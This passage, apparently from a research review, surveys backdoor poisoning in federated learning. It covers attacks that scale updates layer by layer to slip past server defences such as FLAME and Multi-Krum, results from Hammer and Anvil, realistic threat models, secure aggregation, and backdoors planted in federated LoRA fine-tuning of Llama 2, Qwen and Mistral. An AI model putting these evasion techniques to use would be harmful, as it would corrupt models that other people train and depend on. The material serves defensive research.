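Lockdown (2023) intervenes earlier, during local training. Each client trains only its own subset of the weights, and the server prunes weights that appear in too few clients' subsets. This is meant to separate a malicious client's changes from the weights that honest clients train. But a malicious client controls its own training, so the restriction works only as far as the server can enforce it. The pruning may also remove weights that only a few honest clients need.

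*FL-PLAS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) goes further and stops sharing part of the model. It divides the model into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a set of features, and a classifier, which turns those features into a label. Clients upload only the feature extractor and keep their own classifiers.

They based this on a test much like layer substitution. They trained a clean and a backdoored model on handwritten digits, then combined each model's feature extractor with the other's classifier. Whichever feature extractor they used, the backdoor worked every time with the backdoored model's classifier and 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance, with the clean model's.

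Because the server doesn't evaluate clients, FL-PLAS doesn't need most clients to be honest. The table shows results on non-IID data with 90% of clients malicious. The semantic attack labels green cars as birds, and the edge-case attack uses unusual aircraft pictures. The last column gives main-task accuracy under FL-PLAS, followed by the accuracy without an attack.

| Dataset and attack | Success, plain averaging | Success, FLTrust | Success, FL-PLAS | Main-task accuracy |
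|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fixed trigger | 100% | 10% | 10% | 94% / 97% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed trigger | 35% | 11% | 5% | 76% / 79% |
| CIFAR-100, fixed trigger | 49% | 1% | 1% | 47% / 48% |
| CIFAR-10, semantic | 46% | 1% | 0.4% | 77% / 78% |
| CIFAR-10, edge-case | 84% | 85% | 47% | 75% / 79% |

The loss of accuracy is small, though Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it matters more in small networks, where the classifier makes up a larger share of the model. Another drawback of FL-PLAS is that the server never has a complete model to deploy, and a new participant has to train a classifier before it can use the shared part.

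FL-PLAS's protection depends on the backdoor being in the classifier. In a MobileNet test, letting the server aggregate 12 layers instead of 11 raised the backdoor's success rate from 11% to 37%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues did not test FL-PLAS against Neurotoxin or layer-wise poisoning. FL-PLAS would probably often miss layer-wise poisoning, because some of the backdoors that Zhuang and colleagues studied, such as the photo filter in ResNet18, did not depend on the final layer.

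An attack on the feature extractor could also bypass the private classifiers. The attack in *SPA* makes the features of triggered images resemble those of the target class. An honest client's classifier might then assign those images to the target class, even though it was trained only on clean data.

### Limiting the change in every layer

Attackers can prepare for layer-wise inspection too. The attack that Yang and colleagues call layer-wise gradient alignment poisons the whole model but limits how far each layer may move. After each pass over its data, the malicious client compares the length of its update in layer $\ell$ with the length of that layer's last global update, and shrinks its own if it is longer:

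$$\Delta_m^{\ell} \rightarrow \min\left(1,\ \frac{\lVert \Delta_{g,\,t-1}^{\ell} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_m^{\ell} \rVert}\right) \Delta_m^{\ell}$$

Here $\Delta_m^\ell$ is the malicious update and $\Delta_{g,\,t-1}^\ell$ is the global model's change in the previous round. The attacker needs no information beyond the global models it already receives.

Yang and colleagues tested gradient alignment against eight defences on non-IID data, with one malicious client among the ten in each round. For seven of these defences, each cell in the table gives the average backdoor success of layer-wise poisoning, then that of gradient alignment. DnC is a defence that removes outliers by spectral analysis.

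| Server's rule | VGG19, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 91% / 96% | 95% / 97% | 62% / 97% |
| Multi-Krum | 76% / 96% | 92% / 97% | 89% / 94% |
| FLTrust | 97% / 97% | 95% / 92% | 88% / 99% |
| FLAME | 79% / 97% | 90% / 98% | 73% / 100% |
| Multi-Metrics | 85% / 95% | 93% / 98% | 83% / 97% |
| DnC | 94% / 97% | 94% / 97% | 63% / 98% |
| Robust learning rate | 92% / 97% | 89% / 98% | 84% / 100% |
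| FLARE | 94% / 97% | 94% / 96% | 81% / 98% |

They report that, against the eighth defence, DeepSight, gradient alignment did better than layer-wise poisoning in every setting, and layer-wise poisoning failed on CIFAR-100. Beating the robust learning rate or FLARE means little, because the ordinary attack also succeeded against them more than 95% of the time on CIFAR-10. Its success rate averaged less than 8% against Multi-Krum, FLAME, Multi-Metrics and DnC.

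Limiting each layer separately made the backdoor stronger than shrinking the whole update by a single factor, but it did not make the updates harder to detect. When Yang and colleagues tried both methods on VGG19, FLAME accepted 90% of the malicious updates with either one, but the backdoor succeeded 97% of the time with a limit for each layer and 46% with a single factor. According to them, malicious and honest updates differ in how their length is spread over the layers, so a single factor shrinks some small layers more than necessary.

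The high acceptance rates also show that a backdoor spread over the whole model can pass inspection. Multi-Krum accepted 56% of the VGG19 updates from gradient alignment and 63% of those from layer-wise poisoning, so confining the poison to a few layers still helped a little. But gradient alignment produced the stronger backdoor, and it kept working when the attacker took part only once every five rounds, while layer-wise poisoning became almost useless.

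None of the eight defences tests every layer separately, so these results don't show whether the attack would get past one that does. It should pass a test for layers that move too far, but its layers may move too little, because an average of several updates is usually shorter than any one of them. If honest clients' shared movement and individual variation have equal squared lengths, the average of ten updates is about 74% as long as a single one. Every layer that the attacker shrinks also ends up exactly as long as the previous global update in that layer. The server has those lengths and could check for matches, although an attacker who expected this could vary them.

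The shrinking step leaves each layer's direction unchanged, despite the attack's name. FedSurrogate's first stage compares only directions, so shrinking a layer does not hide it there. *FedSurrogate* also introduces an attack designed to align directions, which tests the defence more directly, and the server caught nearly all of that attack's updates.

### Small shifts on every weight

A test of individual weights can miss a small change to all of them. Suppose, as before, that honest updates vary independently on each of 2.7 million weights, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If an attacker shifts every weight by $0.1\sigma$, no single weight looks unusual. But together the shifts add $27{,}000\,\sigma^2$ to the squared distance from the mean, nearly twelve times as much as that squared distance normally varies between clients. A test of total distance would therefore catch this attack, though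 it can miss a large change to a few weights.

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this weakness in median-of-means, a rule that works layer by layer. For each layer, the server divides the clients into random groups, averages each group's updates, and takes the median of those averages for every weight. The malicious clients send greatly enlarged updates, which pull their groups' averages in the attacker's direction and so shift the median slightly for each weight. Across the whole network, these small shifts add up to a backdoor. One malicious client among 20 was not enough, but with two, the backdoor succeeded 99.8% of the time.

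Fenaux and colleagues argue that any single type of defence misses some attacks. Outlier detection and robust aggregation, which they call the anvil, work against updates far from the honest average, while removal methods, which they call the hammer, work against backdoors that change the model only a little. An attacker who knows the defence can change the model by an intermediate amount, so they recommend using both types. Their removal method retrains the global model on clean data held by the server, amounting to 4% of the training set.

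Their attacker is much stronger than usual, since it knows the aggregation rule and sees every honest update before sending its own. The table shows how many of the 20 clients had to be malicious for the attack to reach 50% backdoor success on CIFAR-10. They tested up to eight malicious clients. The last two columns describe the combined defence, with eight malicious clients in the first three rows and the smallest number that reached 50% in the others.

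| Server's rule | Clients needed, rule alone | Clients needed, with retraining | Backdoor success | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

Fenaux and colleagues describe the first three combinations as undefeated, but a backdoor that works 35.5% of the time in a ten-class task still does damage. Accuracy was about 83% to 85% with no defence, so these combinations also lowered it by roughly four to ten points. Two malicious clients still defeated median-of-means after retraining.

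The theory measures a backdoor's strength by the distance between malicious and honest updates, and assumes that small distances are easy to undo. Dormant neurons may be an exception, because retraining on clean data barely changes their weights, so even a small malicious change could survive. Neurotoxin succeeded less than 4% of the time against the three best combinations, even with eight malicious clients, but it doesn't test this exception because it avoids only the busiest weights. Fenaux and colleagues did not try layer-wise poisoning. They designed, but have not run, an attack on AlignIns that would train the update's largest coordinates on clean data and hide the backdoor in the smaller ones that the sign test ignores.

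## How far do the experiments represent real federated systems?

Most of the experiments described so far simulate 10 to 100 clients, and commonly make 10% to 20% of them malicious. Deployed systems are either cross-device or cross-silo. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or other consumer devices, and the server picks a small fraction of them each round. In cross-silo learning, the clients are organisations such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round.

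Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, used this distinction to challenge earlier research on poisoning. The team, which included Google researchers, based its estimates for production systems on surveys and discussions with experts. The first column below describes earlier work on untargeted attacks, which aim only to make the model worse.

| | Earlier experiments | Cross-device systems | Cross-silo systems |
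|---|---|---|---|
| Total clients | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Clients per round | All | A small fraction | All |
| Malicious share, data poisoning | Not the usual focus | At most 0.1% | Possible through poisoned user data |
| Malicious share, model poisoning | 20% to 50% | At most 0.01% | Considered impractical |

Attacks on selected layers or weights are model poisoning, so the 0.01% ceiling on compromised clients applies to them. Even at that ceiling, attacking a keyboard app with a billion installations would involve 100,000 compromised phones. An attacker would have to either buy and unlock devices at about $25 each or build a botnet, and would also have to avoid anti-malware services and keep the attack code working as the app changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a team capable of this could make money more directly through password theft or ad fraud. These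 are expert judgements about cost and motive, and nobody has measured the share of malicious clients in a real system.

At these low rates, attacks lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point when the server used norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, but the tests did not include backdoors. Every honest update works against an untargeted attack, whereas a backdoor can survive if honest training never changes the behaviour it adds. The estimates of how many clients an attacker can control therefore apply to backdoors better than the measurements of damage do.

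### How often does the attacker get a turn?

When the server selects clients at random, malicious clients send, on average, the same share of updates as their share of the population. If 0.01% of all clients are malicious and the server picks ten clients per round, the attacker sends an update about once every 1,000 rounds. If the server picked 5,000 clients per round, the attacker would send an update about every other round, but each update would count for only one five-thousandth of that round's average.

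Zhuang and colleagues' layer-wise attack failed on ResNet18 when 1% of clients were malicious, a share 100 times the estimated maximum for phones. Other attacks also do poorly when few clients are malicious. In *DarkFed*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested two attacks against a server whose only defense was norm clipping. When 20% of clients were malicious, model replacement succeeded 97.9% of the time and 3DFed, a newer attack, succeeded 98.7% of the time. When 1% were malicious, both succeeded about 0.5% of the time.

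Many experiments also guarantee the attacker a place in every round. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if a server picks ten of 100 clients at random each round, about 71 of the 100 must be malicious to give a 99% chance that at least four are picked in a given round. It also puts the chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds at one in 100,000, but that figure applies to a single malicious client. If ten of the 100 are malicious, the chance that the server picks at least one of them five rounds in a row is about 13%.

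Random client selection especially weakens attacks that need several malicious clients in the same round. *BackFed* reports that DBA, which splits its trigger among clients, succeeded 37.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging, compared with 58.2% for an ordinary fixed trigger. On handwritten characters, the figures were 0.2% and 65.2%. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) describes another coordinated attack, tested with 30 of 120 clients selected per round. When 5% of clients were malicious, at least two were selected together in about half of the rounds, and the attack's success varied widely between defences. When 20% were malicious, this happened in over 99% of rounds, and the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time.

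Chen, Zhao and colleagues reran existing attacks, including Neurotoxin, with random client selection, uneven data and unreliable devices, and found that the attacks' success became less stable and depended more on the dataset. Their simulation had only 100 clients, with 1% to 10% of them malicious. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025), an attack paper published a year earlier, also treats about 1% malicious clients as realistic. Experiments have moved closer to production conditions but are still far from those on phones.

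The results also depend on the honest clients' training settings. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, noticed that in the original tests of A3FL, an attack with an optimised trigger, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. A lower rate makes honest clients' updates smaller, so they do less to erase a backdoor. Keeping the rate constant shortened the backdoor's lifespan by up to 79%. Tuning the honest clients' training more carefully shortened it by 98.6% but lowered main-task accuracy by 2.9 points. They did not test Neurotoxin, but its backdoors' lifespans presumably also depend on such settings.

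### How backdoor researchers reply

Li, Wan and colleagues propose that an attacker could run fake clients on phone emulators, instead of breaking into real devices, until the malicious share is back to around 20%. Fake clients have no real training data, so the attacker trains on substitute images. Even training on random noise planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier with 98% success and left the classifier's accuracy at about 89%.

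*Fake or Compromised?* (2024) prices a fake client at $1 and a compromised one at $100. In a system with 3,400 genuine clients, an attacker who wants 5% of clients to be malicious would pay $179 for fake clients or $17,000 for compromised ones. But Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a production service can keep out mass fake accounts, and argue that a service that can't do so should fix the problem before using federated learning. *XFED* (2026), another attack paper, acknowledges that client verification can limit its method.

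Layer-wise poisoning would also work poorly with fake clients, because the attacker needs real data to train its honest models. Neurotoxin takes its mask from the global model, so it depends less on realistic data.

Researchers have also designed backdoor attacks for clients that rarely take part. Qin and colleagues assume an attacker who may control only one client and has few chances to participate, and their optimised trigger worked with one malicious client in 100. Neurotoxin makes backdoors fade more slowly, so they are more likely to survive until the attacker's next turn. But if turns are 1,000 rounds apart, most of the backdoors that Zhang and colleagues tested would not last that long.

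The experiments are closer to cross-silo systems, where one dishonest organisation among ten makes up 10% of the clients and takes part in every round. In *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (2023), an ordinary client-side backdoor on text tasks failed in a cross-device simulation but worked in a cross-silo one. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks in cross-silo systems unlikely because organisations sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. These practices make an attack riskier for the attacker, but random client selection would offer no protection if one happened.

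### Training several models in one round

Layer-wise poisoning takes extra work in each round, both from the selected attacker and from the other malicious clients whose honest models the attack averages. In a cross-device system, only selected clients receive the latest global model, so the selected attacker would have to send it to the others and wait for their results. Chen, Zhao and colleagues point out that extra computation can make a client miss the server's deadline.

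This is probably a smaller obstacle than rare selection. An attacker that controls a phone's software can send the model to a faster computer, and the models in these experiments are small. *BackFed* uses models with fewer than 20 million parameters because phones have limited resources. The largest model in the Neurotoxin experiments was a version of GPT-2 with 120 million parameters.

### When the server sees only the sum

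Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any one of them. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number for every weight. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the sum. If $s_{ij}$ is the secret that clients $i$ and $j$ share, client $i$ sends

$$y_i = \Delta_i + \sum_{j>i} s_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} s_{ji}$$

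Suppose three clients want to change a weight by 2, 3 and −1, and the secrets they share in pairs are 50 (first and second), 20 (first and third) and 70 (second and third). They send 72, 23 and −91. These add up to 4, the same total as the real changes, but the separate numbers reveal nothing useful. Real protocols also use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed maximum, and can recover if a client drops out.

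Multi-Krum, FLAME, FLTrust, AlignIns and FedSurrogate all need individual updates, so they cannot run when the server sees only the sum of the updates. In that case, confining a backdoor to a few layers does not make the attack stealthier, because nobody examines the layers of each update. It may even weaken the backdoor, since poisoning the whole model sometimes produces a stronger one. Avoiding frequently updated weights can still help a backdoor last.

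Norm clipping also stops working. The server can ask clients to clip their own updates, but a malicious client can ignore the request, which makes the old scaling attack possible again. If a greatly enlarged update makes the sum suspiciously large, the server could discard the whole round, but it would not know which client was responsible.

It is unclear how many deployed systems work this way. Chen, Zhao and colleagues list nine industrial platforms and say that more than half do not employ secure aggregation. Their list shows secure aggregation for four of the nine, but three of the other five offer homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation, which can also hide individual updates. Users may also leave a supported feature off. Only two of the nine platforms list a robust aggregation rule such as Krum, so many real servers that can see every update may still run no checks that an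 attacker would need to evade.

### Defences that work on the sum

A server can still limit the length of the combined update, apply only its largest coordinates as SparseFed does, or add noise to the global model. It can also test the finished model on clean data, prune dormant neurons, or retrain it. Fenaux and colleagues retrained the model after aggregation and found that a standard method from centralised training often destroyed it, because the method's high learning rate made the gradients explode. Clipping the gradients fixed this, and the method then removed an ordinary backdoor planted by one client in 20.

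Retraining alone may not be enough, because Fenaux and colleagues rely on inspection or robust aggregation to stop larger changes to the model. Secure aggregation removes that protection unless the server has another way to limit what each client sends.

Cryptographic proofs let a server check an update it cannot see. The client commits to its hidden update and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the update meets a condition, which reveals nothing else about the update. RoFL, one of the systems Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues mention, uses such proofs to enforce limits on the size of updates, which restores norm clipping's protection against scaling. A limit on the whole update's length would still let through a backdoor confined to one layer, but a client could in principle prove that its update stays within a separate limit for each layer, or within a limit on the largest change to any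 weight.

Comparing clients is harder, because a proof about one update doesn't show how far that update is from the others. One compromise is to add up updates securely within small groups and compare the totals. Median-of-means could work on such totals, but Fenaux and colleagues defeated it with two malicious clients out of 20.

Scale is a further limit. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) discusses ELSA, a protocol that verifies correct aggregation even if some participants are malicious, and notes that scaling such methods to language models with billions of parameters still takes substantial resources. The attacker in the paper is the server, which can plant a backdoor in the final model whether or not it sees individual updates.

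### Adapters in large language models

Clients that jointly fine-tune a large language model usually don't train all of it. They freeze the original weights and train small added modules called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. According to *ProtegoFed* (2026), this has become the mainstream approach in federated instruction tuning, and clients and server exchange only the adapters. For a frozen weight matrix $W$, the model uses

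$$W + BA$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. Adapters of rank 32 have 32 rows in $A$ and 32 columns in $B$, or about 262,000 weights together.

When clients train only adapters, "little-used layers" needs a different meaning. The frozen weights are the least-updated weights, since honest clients never update them, but a malicious client can't change them either because the server accepts only adapters. The attacker can choose only among adapter weights, or among the layers that have adapters.

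A small update to an adapter weight doesn't mean that the model barely uses it. Training starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ at random values. The gradient for $A$ is multiplied by $B$, so $A$ doesn't change in the first step, although every input passes through it. An attacker that ranked weights by their earliest changes would wrongly conclude that all of $A$ was unused. Each adapter weight also affects many weights of the combined model. Changing one entry of $B$, for example, changes an entire row of $BA$, so a mask on adapter weights doesn't confine the attack to a few weights of the combined model.

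Adapters also make inspection harder. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) describes poisoning attacks on servers that combine the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately. As a toy example, suppose each matrix is a single number and honest clients send either 1 and 1 or −1 and −1, so the product is always 1. A malicious client that sends 1 and −1 looks normal in each matrix, but its product is −1.

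The small size of adapters does not prevent backdoors. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that poisoned training data reliably plants backdoors in adapters outside federated learning. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested federated fine-tuning of three models with about seven billion parameters each. All ten clients took part in each of 20 rounds, and up to four were malicious. The attackers poisoned their data and multiplied their updates by 1.2. The table gives backdoor success for CTBA, one of five trigger designs, where the attacker wanted either negative answers or refusals. FreqFed is a defence that analyses the frequency components of updates.

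| Model and attacker's goal | Plain averaging | FLAME | FreqFed | FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, negative answers | 92% | 84% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 2, refusals | 91% | 89% | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5, negative answers | 36% | 35% | 36% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5, refusals | 85% | 84% | 84% | 1% |
| Mistral, negative answers | 33% | 31% | 30% | 4% |
| Mistral, refusals | 36% | 17% | 27% | 0% |

FedGraph links clients whose updates point in similar directions and groups them by their position in the resulting network. It relies on malicious clients resembling each other more than honest ones do, which would not happen with a lone attacker. The paper's jailbreak results are less informative about backdoors. With plain averaging and the simplest trigger, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 48% of the time with the trigger and 44% without it, so the poisoning had mostly made the model less safe in general.

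Chen, Xu and colleagues attribute the older defences' failure partly to the size of language-model updates, but the Llama 2 adapters had 16.8 million trainable weights, not many more than ResNet18's 11 million. By contrast, in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026), Krum and FreqFed kept backdoor success near zero as long as clean clients were the majority, but failed when small amounts of poisoned data were spread over many clients.

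None of these experiments restricts the backdoor to selected adapters or layers. Apparently no one has published a test of whether doing so would help a malicious client get past the server's defenses in federated LoRA training, or of which adapters would be critical. Chen, Xu and colleagues warn that inspecting adapters layer by layer could cause false alarms because the layers' updates depend on one another, but they did not test this. The closest evidence comes from Choe and colleagues' work on GPT-2, where choosing the right layers made a backdoor last longer, but their clients trained the model's own weights.

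### Has it happened?

There seems to be no publicly documented case of a client planting a backdoor in a deployed federated system. The attacks described above all took place in simulations or on researchers' own models. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because a successful backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged, and a service that uses secure aggregation has no individual updates to examine afterwards.
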